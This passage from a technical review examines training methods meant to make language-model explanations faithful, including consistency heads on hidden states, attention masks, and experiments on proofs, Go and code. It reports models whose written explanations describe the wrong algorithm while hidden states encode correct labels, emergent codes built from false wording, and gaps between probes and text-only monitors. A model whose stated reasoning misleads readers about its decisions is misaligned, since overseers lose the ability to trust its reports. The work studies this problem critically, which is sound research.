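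Masked label regularisation, from Veerubhotla and colleagues' study, works on the opposite order, where the label comes first. It trains an explainer, a model that receives x and a label and writes the explanation. The penalty discourages the explainer from writing confidently when a mask hides the label:

−log p(r | x, c) − λ H(r | x, mask)

H is the entropy of the explanation's tokens, which is high when the model is uncertain about what to write, and λ was 0.0001. For new questions, c came from a separate model that predicted labels. The researchers then trained a student to produce the label and explanation together, giving each label token four or nine times the weight of an explanation token to offset the label's small share of the loss.

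The penalty made the student's explanations depend more on the label. The share of inputs for which it wrote a different explanation for each possible label rose from 78.4% to 88.7%, but two explanations count as different if they differ by a single word. A more demanding measure is how much the explanation helped a simulator predict the student's label. This rose only from 7.62 to 7.88 points on average, and on e-SNLI it fell from 6.01 to 4.54. One possible reason is that the explainer can satisfy the penalty by becoming uncertain whenever its input contains a mask, without making better use of real labels.

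Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, tried to connect two separate tasks. Their student either predicts the label or writes the explanation, depending on a prefix in the input. The loss is

0.5 L_label + 0.5 L_explanation + 0.1 L_match

L_match is the cross-entropy between two lists of word probabilities, one for each task. Each list contains, for every word in the vocabulary, the highest probability that the model assigns to it at any position in the output. L_match therefore falls when the same words are probable in both tasks.

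They present this as a way to maximise the mutual information between the two tasks' internal features. The derivation doesn't establish that, because it maximises an upper bound, which can rise without the mutual information rising. L_match also ignores word order and may reward an explanation simply for containing the answer.

The accuracy of T5 with 220 million parameters rose by 2.5 points on arithmetic problems and 1.6 points on a difficult inference dataset, but did not change on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate 50 explanations per dataset. The correlation between an explanation's rating and the label's correctness rose from 0.12 to 0.42 on arithmetic but fell from 0.66 to 0.53 on commonsense questions. Even a strong correlation would not show that the student uses its explanation to predict the label, since it makes that prediction without access to the explanation.

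### Supervised explanations against answer-only reward

A more recent comparison tests whether a student's explanations agree with its labels after it trains on explanations from a teacher that knows the label. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether an image persuasively conveys a message, such as "Make coffee at home". They used 823 training examples and 206 test examples on which human raters largely agreed, and no message appeared in both sets.

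Four teacher models received the correct label and explained it in response to seven prompts. Some prompts asked for a general explanation, some for specific visual details, and some for evidence on both sides. This gave about 5,700 explanations per teacher. Each teacher had a student model from the same family, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, that learned to write the explanation and then the label.

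To measure consistency, GPT-5 read only the student's explanation and judged whether it supported the conclusion that the image was persuasive. An output passed if this matched the student's decision. GPT-5's judgements agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators. The researchers also tested sensitivity by editing the image to weaken the evidence that the explanation cited. An output passed if the edit made the student less confident in its original decision. The averages across the four students were:

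| Training | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 75.1% |
| Reward for the answer only | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| Supervised explanations | 99.1% | 65.7% |

Models trained with supervised explanations scored about 9 points higher on consistency than the untrained models and about 7 points higher than models trained with answer-only reward. Most of the gain came from two students, Gemma and LLaVA, which started at about 84%. The other two started at 96% or higher and had little room to improve.

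The comparison with reinforcement learning covers only one version of answer-only reward, in which the researchers applied the training signal to the answer's token and not to the explanation. They also trained a version that applied it to both, which is closer to common practice, but didn't report its consistency. Still, the outputs illustrate the problem with rewarding only the answer. In one setting, 17 of the 21 inconsistent outputs had the correct label and so would have earned full reward.

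Supervised explanations agreed with the student's decisions more often, but they less often cited evidence that mattered to those decisions. Sensitivity fell by about 9 points. Irrelevant edits reduced the student's confidence about 49% of the time, so the 65.7% is not far above what any visible change would produce. Lee and colleagues suggest that the teachers cited minor details along with important ones, and that the students learned to do the same.

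The students' mistakes also became more convincing. After training, 74% to 81% of each student's wrong decisions came with an explanation that was consistent with the decision and supported by the image, compared with 40% to 65% before training. For three of the four trained students, such explanations were about as common with wrong decisions as with right ones, so a reader could infer almost nothing from a good explanation about whether the decision was correct. Supervised training towards y can be expected to produce these coherent errors, and they undermine ZARA's assumption that a plausible explanation indicates a correct answer.

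### How the teacher gives the answer away

A teacher given the label tends to state it in its explanation. One prompt in the persuasion study stated that the image failed to convey its message persuasively and asked why. The natural reply begins by repeating that verdict, and some of the students' explanations begin "The image fails to be persuasive because". A judge can match that opening to the decision without considering the reasons that follow. This probably accounts for some of the 99.1% consistency, though the study doesn't show how much.

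Lee and colleagues checked whether knowing the label changed what the teachers wrote. The teachers' explanations were very similar in meaning whether they were told the label or reached the correct one on their own. But both kinds of explanation can state the verdict, so their similarity doesn't rule out leakage. The researchers acknowledge that the teachers may still have been justifying an answer they had been given.

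SCOTT's teacher provides a clear example. The question was whether the writer Sam Harris worships the Hindu god Shiva, and the answer was no. The teacher wrote one explanation with ordinary decoding and another with contrastive decoding:

| Decoding | Reasons | Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Harris is a Hindu, and Shiva is a Hindu god | Harris does not worship Shiva | No |
| Contrastive | Harris is an atheist, and Shiva is a Hindu god | Harris does not worship Shiva | No |

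The first explanation wrongly describes Harris as a Hindu, so its reasons support the answer yes. Its conclusion is no only because the teacher already had the answer. A student can learn the label equally well from either explanation by copying the "not" in the conclusion.

Training on thousands of pairs like the first would produce encouraging results. The label loss would be close to zero, and an entailment filter would probably pass most pairs because the conclusion entails the label. If the trainer swapped in an explanation that concluded "Harris worships Shiva", the student would copy that conclusion and change its answer to yes, which looks like causal use. SCOTT's counterfactual loss would reward this copying. CREST's follow-up questions wouldn't detect it, since an explanation that merely names the correct option contains everything needed to answer them.

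In this case the label does depend on the explanation, but only on its last sentence, which states the conclusion. The student also writes that sentence, and it can choose the conclusion from x without using the reasons before it. The reasons may therefore still have no effect on the label.

A trainer can test whether the student copies its label from the explanation's conclusion by reversing the conclusion and leaving the reasons unchanged. If the label matches the conclusion every time, even when the reasons clearly support the opposite label, the student is copying. Deleting the conclusion shows whether the reasons have any influence by themselves. Leakage-adjusted scoring addresses the same problem across a whole test set by separating explanations that reveal the label from those that don't. Removing concluding sentences before training would prevent the easiest form of copying, but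 not every form, because a phrase such as "Just because" within the reasons can also reveal the label.

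## Training the explanation's hidden states to predict the label

Ananthula and Kumarappan train the hidden states that the model computes over the explanation, whereas the filters and losses described so far act on the explanation's text or the label's probability. They use a consistency head that has to predict the verifier's verdict from those hidden states. They treat being able to decode the verdict this way as necessary for faithfulness, because an explanation whose hidden states carry no information about the verdict can't be explaining it.

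### The head and the loss

Each training example is a single string with markers between its parts: the input x, then the explanation r, then the label c. In the proof-checking experiment, x is a theorem with a candidate proof, and y is the verdict of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The method adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Run the model over the string and take the final hidden states h₁, …, hₙ at the n tokens of the explanation.
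2. Average them to get one vector, z = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. This is called mean pooling.
3. Compute one score per label with a linear layer, Wz + b, and turn the scores into probabilities q with a softmax.
4. Compute the consistency loss, L_cons = −log q(y).

The full loss is

L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

L_LM is the next-token loss on the string. L_claim is an optional extra term for the label that offsets the label's small share of L_LM, a problem that *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) also describes. The two λ values are weights, and λ_cons was 0.5 in most runs.

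Training updates the head and the model together. In a GPT-style model, each hidden state depends on every token up to that position, so the states over the explanation depend on x as well as r. The consistency loss is equally low whether the verdict in those states comes from the explanation's wording or the model works it out from the input and carries it forward to the explanation's positions.

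### A small example

Suppose an explanation has three tokens with the two-dimensional hidden states (0.2, 1.0), (1.0, 0.4) and (1.8, 0.1). Their average is z = (1.0, 0.5). If the head's score for "accept" is z₁ − z₂ = 0.5 and its score for "reject" is z₂ − z₁ = −0.5, the softmax gives q(accept) = 0.73 and q(reject) = 0.27.

If Lean rejects the proof, L_cons = −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, which adds 0.66 to the total loss when λ_cons is 0.5. The gradient of L_cons with respect to each of the three hidden states is (0.49, −0.49). Subtracting this gradient from every state would shift their average to (0.51, 0.99) and raise q(reject) to 0.72. Real training changes the weights that produce the states, but it pushes the states in the same direction.

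Averaging the hidden states gives all three tokens the same gradient. The loss therefore doesn't require the verdict to be encoded in the tokens that state the reason. A model could lower the loss by encoding a little of the verdict in every token's hidden state, including the one for "the".

The calculation also never uses the model's own answer. If the model outputs "accept" in this example, the head's target is still "reject". The head learns to predict the verifier's verdict y, so we can use its accuracy to learn about the model's label c only when c equals y.

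### Which tokens to average

The designer can also pool over other tokens. Ananthula and Kumarappan tried the proof, the full sequence and, as a control, a deliberately wrong span. The proof comes before the explanation, so a head that pools the proof's hidden states measures what the model has extracted from the input. A span that includes the label token is a poor choice because that token is the correct label during training, so the head can read the answer from it.

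*CLSGen* (2026) puts its classification head on the last token of the input. The model then writes an explanation followed by a label, and the training loss adds the head's loss to the next-token loss. The head's prediction can't depend on the explanation, because the model hasn't written it yet. This design may improve the representation that the explanation and label share, but nothing in it links the explanation to the label.

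### Hiding the input from the label

The consistency loss doesn't require the model to use the explanation when it chooses the label. To enforce this, Ananthula and Kumarappan propose an optional mask on attention, which lets a token's hidden state draw on the states of earlier tokens. The mask sets the attention scores from label tokens to input tokens to minus infinity, so the corresponding attention weights are zero after the softmax. Label tokens can then attend only to the explanation, whose tokens can still attend to the input.

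Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tested a similar mask on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They applied it only while the model was answering, and on multiple-choice questions they hid the question but left the answer options visible. They also fine-tuned the models with three extra losses, one of which resembles SCOTT's counterfactual loss. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

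| Version | Accuracy | Answers that changed when dots replaced the explanation | Answers that changed when the question changed but the explanation didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Extra losses only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

The mask had a much larger effect than the extra losses and reduced accuracy only slightly, although on the harder ARC-Challenge the mask alone lowered it from 86.2% to 84.4%. The rise from 4.2% to 61.0% is partly automatic, because once the mask hides the question and dots replace the explanation, the model has little information left except the options.

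A mask also leaves an indirect route from the question to the answer. The model has access to the question when it computes the explanation's hidden states, so those states can carry information about the question that isn't in the explanation's words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in their formal analysis, and one of their results suggests that it happens. Without a mask, their trained model changed 22.6% of its answers to StrategyQA's true-or-false questions when the question changed. When they hid the whole question from the answer tokens, it changed 65.0%. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of judging a statement that the model doesn't have access to. But a model that was guessing would change its answer at most half the time, so information about the new question probably reached the answer through the explanation's hidden states.

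Deleting the question and recomputing the hidden states from the explanation's text would prevent those states from carrying information directly from the question. Wang and colleagues tried this on ARC-Easy with the same trained model. Accuracy was 93.8%, almost the same as with the mask, but changing the question still changed 20.2% of the answers. That figure should be close to zero when the model can't see the question. Random sampling or altered answer options may have contributed, and the StrategyQA figure may contain some of the same error.

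The indirect route matters more when a designer combines the mask with the consistency loss. The loss rewards the model for storing the verdict in the explanation's hidden states, and the mask makes the label depend on those states. The verdict can then pass from the input to the label through those states, whatever words the explanation contains.

### LeanCheck

Ananthula and Kumarappan built LeanCheck, a proof-checking dataset of 1,000 training and 200 test examples, from six simple theorem templates, such as a + b = b + a. They made incorrect proofs by altering correct ones in seven ways, such as citing the rule for multiplication in a proof about addition. Lean accepted 520 of the training proofs and rejected 480. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes through the data.

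They also built 200 crossed examples in which the proof and the explanation point to opposite verdicts. In one, a correct proof of "p and q" comes with the explanation "A proof of p alone does not prove the conjunction p and q". The last two columns show how often the head's prediction matched each side:

| Tokens the head pools | Head accuracy | Model's label accuracy | Head follows explanation | Head follows proof |
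|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 100% | 64.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Proof | 100% | 91.5% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Full sequence | 100% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong span | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Explanation, random labels | 41.0% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| No consistency loss | 51.0% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

A single prediction can't match two opposite labels, so 100% and 1.0% should not occur together. If two of the 200 crossed examples didn't really conflict, that would explain the sums in every row.

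Each head's prediction followed the tokens it pooled, which the paper presents as its clearest result. For the proof head, this follows from the architecture. The proof comes before the explanation, and GPT-2's hidden states can't depend on later tokens, so the proof head had no access to the explanation. The explanation head could have followed the proof, because the states it pooled could carry information from earlier tokens, but it followed the explanation every time.

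It probably did so because the wording was enough to predict the verdict. Ananthula and Kumarappan drew the explanations from separate pools of phrases for accepted and rejected proofs, with four phrasings for each of the six kinds of theorem and five for each of the seven kinds of error. Each of these roughly 59 phrasings occurs with only one verdict in ordinary examples, so a lookup table could score 100% without using the proofs. Some phrasings, such as "The candidate proof and theorem target align at the type-checker level", hardly give a reason.

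Another of their tests would rule this out only if both examples in a pair had the same explanation. The test used 100 pairs of examples with the same theorem and proofs that differ in one line, and the explanation head gave the right verdict for both members of every pair. According to the paper's appendix, both members also have the same explanation, which would mean that the head must have used information from the proof. But the explanations differ in the pair that the appendix prints. One concludes that the proof "verifies" and the other describes a lemma that doesn't match the goal. When the explanations differ, the lookup table would pass this test too.

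The label accuracies are another reason for caution. With the explanation head, the model's own label was correct only 64.0% of the time while the head was always correct, so the two disagreed on 36% of the test examples. The correct verdict was easy to read from the hidden states, but the model often failed to use it for its own label. A model whose head learned random labels had a higher label accuracy, 77.5%. Each version was trained only once, so we can't tell whether that difference would recur, but it shows that label accuracy here can change for reasons other than the head learning the right verdict.

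### Win rates in Go

The Go experiment has ten possible labels instead of two. Ananthula and Kumarappan took 3,748 positions from 954 reviewed games and used KataGo, an open-source Go engine, to estimate Black's chance of winning from each one. The label is the ten-percentage-point band that contains this estimate. They kept all positions from a game in either the training set or the test set, so the model couldn't benefit from having seen a similar position from the same game.

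They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch. It read a list of stones and their coordinates, then a commentary, then the label. The consistency head predicted the band from the hidden states over the commentary. A separate output estimated the exact win probability from the hidden state at the label, and its squared error was the extra label term in the loss.

The consistency head reached 81.1% accuracy with all the losses, 78.7% without the win-probability term, and 16.0% after training on random labels. Without a consistency loss, the head was untrained and scored 25.1%, less than the roughly 28% or more it would get by always guessing the most common band.

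The commentary itself may account for much of the remaining gap. The paper illustrates the experiment with a human reviewer's remark ("I would prefer to be white here"), but according to its appendix, the small model's commentary came from templates that used the balance of stones, control of the centre and KataGo's win probability. The text therefore already contained the target that the head had to predict from it.

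The swap test, however, suggests that wording alone doesn't determine the head's predictions. When the researchers replaced the commentary with one from another position, the head followed the new commentary's label 52% to 55% of the time and the original label about 14% of the time. A head that depended only on wording would make the same prediction for a commentary whatever the board, so it should have followed the new label about 81% of the time. The lower rate implies that the board also influenced the hidden states over the commentary. The board might have supplied useful information, or the mismatch might have disrupted the states.

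Ananthula and Kumarappan also trained a larger model, the 20-billion-parameter open-weight GPT-OSS, on real commentary from human reviewers. It learned to predict nine properties of each position, including the win-rate band. Its accuracy on the bands was 31.5%, barely above what always guessing the same band would give if the bands were distributed as before. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare bands as much weight as common ones, was 0.177. The large model did far worse on human commentary than the small one did on templates that contained the answer, but the comparison isn't clean because this run had only 1,000 training examples and differed in other ways.

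### An explanation that the model writes itself

In LeanCheck, the head pooled hidden states over explanations that the researchers supplied. Another of their synthetic experiments is closer to real use because the model writes its own explanation, then gives a number or the band that number falls in. They trained a two-layer model on 2,048 examples and tested it on 512. The head predicted the correct band 100% of the time, compared with 4.1% without a consistency loss and 16.4% with random labels.

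The paper calls this its strongest result and reports "perfect counterfactual following", based on scores of 0.000 for "Swap" and 1.000 for "Orig". The table defines Swap as how often the head follows the label of the swapped explanation, and Orig as how often it keeps the original label. By those definitions, the head never followed the swapped explanation. In the paper's LeanCheck, Go and fact-checking tables, a high Swap score indicates success.

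The researchers may have reversed the two columns or their definitions, in which case the head did follow the explanation. If the table is right, the head kept predicting the original label after the explanation changed. The model could have carried that label forward from the input, and then we could learn nothing about the explanation's content from the 100% accuracy. The model may also have overwritten the swapped explanation with its own, so that the swap had no effect. Printing the head's predictions for a few swapped examples would show whether they follow the swapped explanation. Until someone checks this, the run isn't evidence that the head depends on the explanation.

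### Using the loss in practice

The span should leave out the label and any sentence that announces it. A head that pools over a conclusion can succeed because the model is about to write the label, even if the reasons before the conclusion carry no information about the label. On a synthetic task where chance was about 18%, Han and colleagues' probe read Qwen3.5-4B's final answer correctly 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 38.9%.

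A trainer should fit a probe to the frozen model before adding any loss, because the label may already be decodable, especially on easy tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that probes could predict DeepSeek R1's answers to MMLU questions from early in the reasoning, well before a monitor given only the text could identify them. On the paper's measure, the gap between probe and monitor was 0.417 for MMLU but only 0.012 for the harder GPQA questions. If a frozen probe already predicts the label almost perfectly, the consistency loss can add little.

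If the probe fails, the probe itself may be at fault. Han and colleagues checked for this by adding an artificial answer signal to the hidden states, and their probe recovered it at a tenth of its full strength. This shows that the probe can detect a signal of that form, but the model may store its own answer in a different form.

LeanCheck and the Go experiment most need a control classifier that sees only the explanation's text. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used a text-only baseline when they studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. Before the model began to reason, a probe on its hidden states predicted the decision with an area under the ROC curve of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the conversation's text scored 0.631, so the hidden states added almost nothing. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, but by then the hidden states also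 contained information about the text the model had just written. A second probe predicted the model's reason for speaking, and its predictions matched the reason stated in the text more closely than the correct one. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe applied after the reasoning may only recover the explanation's wording.

The equivalent control for a consistency head is a word-count classifier trained on the explanations alone. If it is as accurate as the head, the head's accuracy doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything beyond the wording. Better data would make the label harder to predict from word counts. In LeanCheck, an explanation could state what the cited lemma proves and what the theorem requires, without saying whether they match. The same sentence about a lemma would then appear with both verdicts, depending on the theorem, and the head would have to use the relation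 between the lemma and the theorem.

Two other checks take almost no work. Comparing the head's prediction with the model's own label on each example would expose the 36% disagreement in LeanCheck. Papers can also report the score for always guessing the most common label, or a measure that weights all labels equally. In Mendi and Bent's data, speaking was the right choice only about 13% of the time, so a classifier that always recommended silence would be about 87% accurate.

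The loss is most useful when another program reads the hidden states, such as a monitor that needs to detect a verdict before the model outputs it. It is a poor choice for improving explanations that people read, since it doesn't reward better wording, as the code model's account of a sorting routine showed. If the only aim is more accurate labels, giving the label term a larger weight is simpler and worth trying first.

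## When the hidden states agree and the written explanation does not

A model can satisfy the consistency loss while writing about the wrong thing. Ananthula and Kumarappan found this in their experiment on code, where each example contained a short function, an explanation and tags stating the function's properties. There were 12 kinds of label, including running time, memory use, the class of algorithm, whether the function modifies its input and whether it has a bug, with 62 possible values in total. Each kind of label had its own consistency head.

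With the consistency loss, the 12 heads averaged 98.6% accuracy after 20 passes through the data. Without it they averaged 28.6%, not far from the 22% expected from random guessing, so these heads were probably untrained, like those in the synthetic runs. The paper also concludes that the loss helps most with fine-grained labels. It raised accuracy from 13.4% to 99.0% on the class of algorithm, which has seven possible values, but only from 77.4% to 98.8% on whether the function modifies its input, which has two. Untrained heads would produce this pattern too, because a random guess is more likely to be right with two options than with seven.

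The 98.6% score is also easier to reach than it looks. The 3,000 training examples came from 60 templates, and the 500 validation examples apparently came from the same ones. Identifying the template would be enough to determine all 12 labels, which would explain why no head scored below 97%.

### Correct tags, wrong algorithm

Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list and swaps it into place. Its running time is O(n²), so it grows with the square of the list's length n. For a selection sort function, the model's tags correctly gave O(n²) time, constant memory and no bug, but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the time as O(n).

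Other outputs went wrong in the same way. For a function that tests whether a number is prime, the model described a recursive binary search. For a Caesar cipher, it described a search for the longest palindrome in a string, including a bug in the search's last line. These are competent explanations of other functions, and the detail about the bug suggests that the model was reproducing an explanation from its training data.

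The explanations that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed stated the right time complexity about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. This gap may not mean much. Related runs scored between 20% and 30%, always in steps of five points, which suggests samples of 20, and random guessing would get four or fewer out of 20 right about 15% of the time. A score below chance is also unsurprising if the text always describes some other function, because with six functions, two for each complexity, a randomly chosen other function has the right complexity only one time in five.

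### The decoding fault

In the first version of the experiment the text looked much worse. The model produced strings such as "Computesprefixsumarray", and only 2.2% of its tags were right. The researchers traced this to their tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and joins them up again. They repeated the main runs on 19 templates with GPT-2's standard tokenizer, and the text became fluent. The 98.6% therefore comes from the first version and the high tag accuracy from the second:

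| Model | Consistency loss | Head accuracy | Tags correct | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Yes | 100% | 98.3% | 0.294 |
| Pretrained | No | 18.5% | 98.3% | 0.296 |
| Pretrained | Random labels | 55.0% | 100% | 0.271 |
| From scratch | Yes | 100% | 98.3% | 0.286 |
| From scratch | No | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0.407 |
| From scratch | Random labels | 54.4% | 97.5% | 0.407 |

Word overlap is BLEU-1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many of the generated words also occur in the reference explanation.

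The tags were about as accurate without the consistency loss as with it, and the model wrote the wrong text in both cases, so the loss explains neither. Its only clear effect was on the score of heads that received no training without it. We don't know whether the labels were already decodable without the loss, because nobody fitted a fresh probe to the baseline.

### Four attempts to explain or close the gap

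One possible reason for the gap is that the models were too weak to write a proper explanation. To test this, Ananthula and Kumarappan took a pretrained GPT-2 and an untrained copy, both with 124 million parameters, and trained each three times. The pretrained model learned faster, with a next-token loss of 1.19 after one pass compared with 2.59 for the untrained copy, but their final word overlap was about the same (0.191 against 0.183). They conclude that the gap doesn't depend on scale. However, they varied only the starting weights and not the model's size, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would do better.

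They also raised the weight λ_cons in steps from 1 to 10,000. Word overlap stayed between 0.200 and 0.219, and the heads were perfect throughout. The weight made no difference because a larger weight only made training push the loss L_cons closer to zero. L_cons ended at about 0.00004 with a weight of 1, 0.000007 with a weight of 5 and 0.000001 with a weight of 25, so the weighted term λ_cons L_cons was between 0.00002 and 0.00004 in all three runs.

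Another variant tried to force the signal through the words by having its heads read the model's next-word probabilities at each position in the explanation, instead of the hidden states. The heads averaged only 55.0% on the 12 labels, slightly less than the 56.2% for heads trained on random labels. In a simpler version with three labels, they reached 69.7%. Even a perfect score would not have guaranteed correct text, because a model can encode a label in the probabilities of words it never picks. When the researchers also dropped the next-token loss on the explanation, the model wrote nothing readable. They didn't repeat these runs with the corrected tokenizer, so the figures for text quality are unreliable.

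The last variant used a mask that let the tags attend only to the explanation. On the three-label version, the heads scored 100% and the tags were correct 80% of the time. Yet when the researchers checked 20 explanations by hand, none described what the function did, and only 7 of the 20 had correct tags. Information about the function evidently still reached the tags through the explanation's hidden states, which the mask doesn't block, while the explanation's words described something else.

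### The case for a structural gap

Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the gap is structural because the consistency loss scores a representation, and only the next-token loss has a gradient path to the words. They say no loss weight can change that, and add that the gradient of the consistency loss disappears once the heads are perfect.

Training can make the label easier to decode from the hidden states without changing the written explanation. The model scores next words by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix U, while the head that predicts the label multiplies the averaged states by its own matrix W. If training shifts the states by a vector d, the word scores change by Ud and the head's scores by Wd. When Ud is small and Wd is large, the label becomes easy to decode but the words stay the same. This shift lowers the consistency loss as much as one that also corrects the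 text.

GPT-2 may have room for such a shift. Its final hidden states have 768 dimensions, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that roughly a dozen directions in that space have almost no direct effect on the word scores. But according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), neurons that write to these directions still affect predictions, and in GPT-2 about 80% of their effect comes through the step that rescales the hidden state. Rescaling changes the model's confidence more than it changes which word ranks first. The code experiment didn't test whether the labels were stored in these directions.

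The vanishing gradient is a familiar problem with classifiers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) includes a small demonstration in which a network could separate two classes by their horizontal position alone. The network never learned to use their vertical position, because examples it already classified correctly produced almost no gradient. Similarly, once the heads can read the labels in the easiest way, the consistency loss stops training the model to do anything harder, such as describe the right algorithm.

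### Shared weights

Both losses update the layers that produce the hidden states from which the model generates its words, so either loss can change the text. The claim that only the next-token loss can do so is too strong.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each question with a version in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Their loss penalised the distance between the model's hidden states on the altered prompt and the original model's states on the plain one, at every layer and over the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. The loss never scored a response, but even with a weight of 0.0001 it changed what the models wrote. After training, Gemma 2 2B resisted the wrong suggestion on 64% of exam questions, up from about 49%.

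So a loss on a representation can affect what the model writes. But this loss constrains the model far more tightly than a consistency head does. If the states at the end of the two prompts matched exactly, the model would begin both responses with the same word. Training with a consistency head requires only that one average at the last layer fall on the correct side of a few boundaries, and the model can meet that requirement while writing almost any text. Irpan and colleagues found that training on the text itself worked much better than training on hidden states for a different purpose, resisting prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on text and 38.1% of the time after training on hidden states.

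### Explanations that were wrong by design

A more serious objection is that Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired each function in the training data with an explanation of something else. They acknowledge that the text is unfaithful "partly by training-data design", but argue that their conclusion still holds because even a weight of 10,000 didn't move the text towards the right algorithm.

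That is a very hard test for the consistency loss. The next-token loss directly penalised the model for writing the correct explanation, and it stayed active through all 20 passes, while the consistency loss stopped contributing after the first. By the end, the next-token loss was about 0.06. If that is an average per token, the model typically gave each next token in its training text a probability of around 94%, so it had learned that text closely, including the wrong explanations. The consistency loss failed to overcome this supervision, but it might still affect text that the training data doesn't determine.

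Training on mismatched data produces the same pattern without any consistency loss. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. One model learned from correct solutions and another from solutions to unrelated problems. On problems of the same length as those in training, the second model still answered 81.7% correctly, but it never wrote a valid solution. Much like the code model, it had learned to produce right answers after text about something else. A model that gave only the answer scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text did not improve accuracy.

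The model that learned from correct solutions nearly always wrote valid ones on familiar problems. Even at 15 operations, the longest in training, only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid solution. That share rose to 31.6% at 23 operations. About half of those invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Matched examples therefore closed most of the gap on familiar problems but much less of it on harder ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) had earlier found both effects in models trained on a formal solver's steps. Training on corrupted steps left performance largely unchanged, and models trained only on correct steps sometimes reached correct solutions through invalid steps.

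The wrong explanations may even have helped the heads. When the researchers swapped in another example's explanation, the heads' predictions almost always followed it, with a score of 0.978 out of 1. That would be surprising if the explanations were unrelated to the labels, but it would make sense if each function always came with the same wrong explanation. "The sum of a list" would then reliably indicate selection sort, and hence O(n²). The paper doesn't specify how explanations were paired with functions, but listing the explanations attached to each template would show this.

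Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed this kind of code emerge without anyone designing it. One network described a hidden state in words, and a second network, trained alongside it, rebuilt the state from the description. In all five standard runs, the pair came to rely on false wording. A separately trained network given the same rebuilding task relied far less on that wording but still relied on true statements. A text can therefore carry information to a classifier that has learned the code and still mislead a person.

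Gaps of this sort can also arise without mismatched training. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could classify the capabilities that a task requires. Probes on its hidden states got all three parts of the classification right 94.02% of the time, compared with 68.04% for the model's own written answers. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled data, while the model had only four examples in its prompt. Some of the 26-point gap may therefore reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the categories. The study also tested written labels, not explanations.

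### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

The obvious next step is to keep the consistency loss and give each function its own explanation. A full experiment needs four runs, one for each combination of matched or mismatched explanations with or without the loss, and it should test the models on unseen templates. On familiar templates, matched explanations would probably produce near-perfect text without the loss, as the correct solutions did in Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, so the loss would have little room to improve it.

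If the matched runs produce correct explanations for new functions with or without the loss, then the mismatched data caused the original failure. If the text is better with the loss than with matched data alone, then the loss does affect the written explanation. The structural account predicts that the loss will raise decodability on the new functions without improving the text.

A better test would pair each function with the correct explanation half the time and a wrong one the other half. The next-token loss would then favour neither, so any consistent shift towards the correct text would have to come from the consistency loss. A large shift seems unlikely, since the consistency loss scores the hidden states over whichever explanation the example contains. But this would test the structural claim directly, unlike raising λ_cons while the next-token loss trained the model to write the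 wrong text.

### What a score on hidden states is good for

The heads were perfect and nearly all the tags were correct, but the text was about a different algorithm. This one counterexample is enough to establish that even a perfect score on hidden states doesn't show that the text is correct. Any test of the text has to take the text itself as input. For selection sort, a few lines of code could extract "O(n)" from the explanation and compare it with the O(n²) in the tag.

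Hidden states can still help with such a check if someone compares them with the text claim by claim. Dingeto added linear heads to the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model, so that chosen words from its input stayed decodable. A separate network then learned to describe the hidden states. Its statements about the chosen words were true only 44% to 46% of the time, up from near zero without the heads. A fresh probe distinguished the true statements from the false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training.

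Dingeto measured decodability only with fresh probes, because a head trained together with the model can give misleading results. With 512 chosen words, most of them rare, one head reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent. A fresh probe showed that the training had not made anything decodable.

Ananthula and Kumarappan propose closing the gap with reinforcement learning in which a verifier scores the label the model outputs. This would change very little in the code experiment, because about 98% of the tags were already correct and the selection-sort output would receive the full reward. The reward would have to depend on what a reader learns from the explanation itself.

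## Rewarding explanations from which the answer can be recovered

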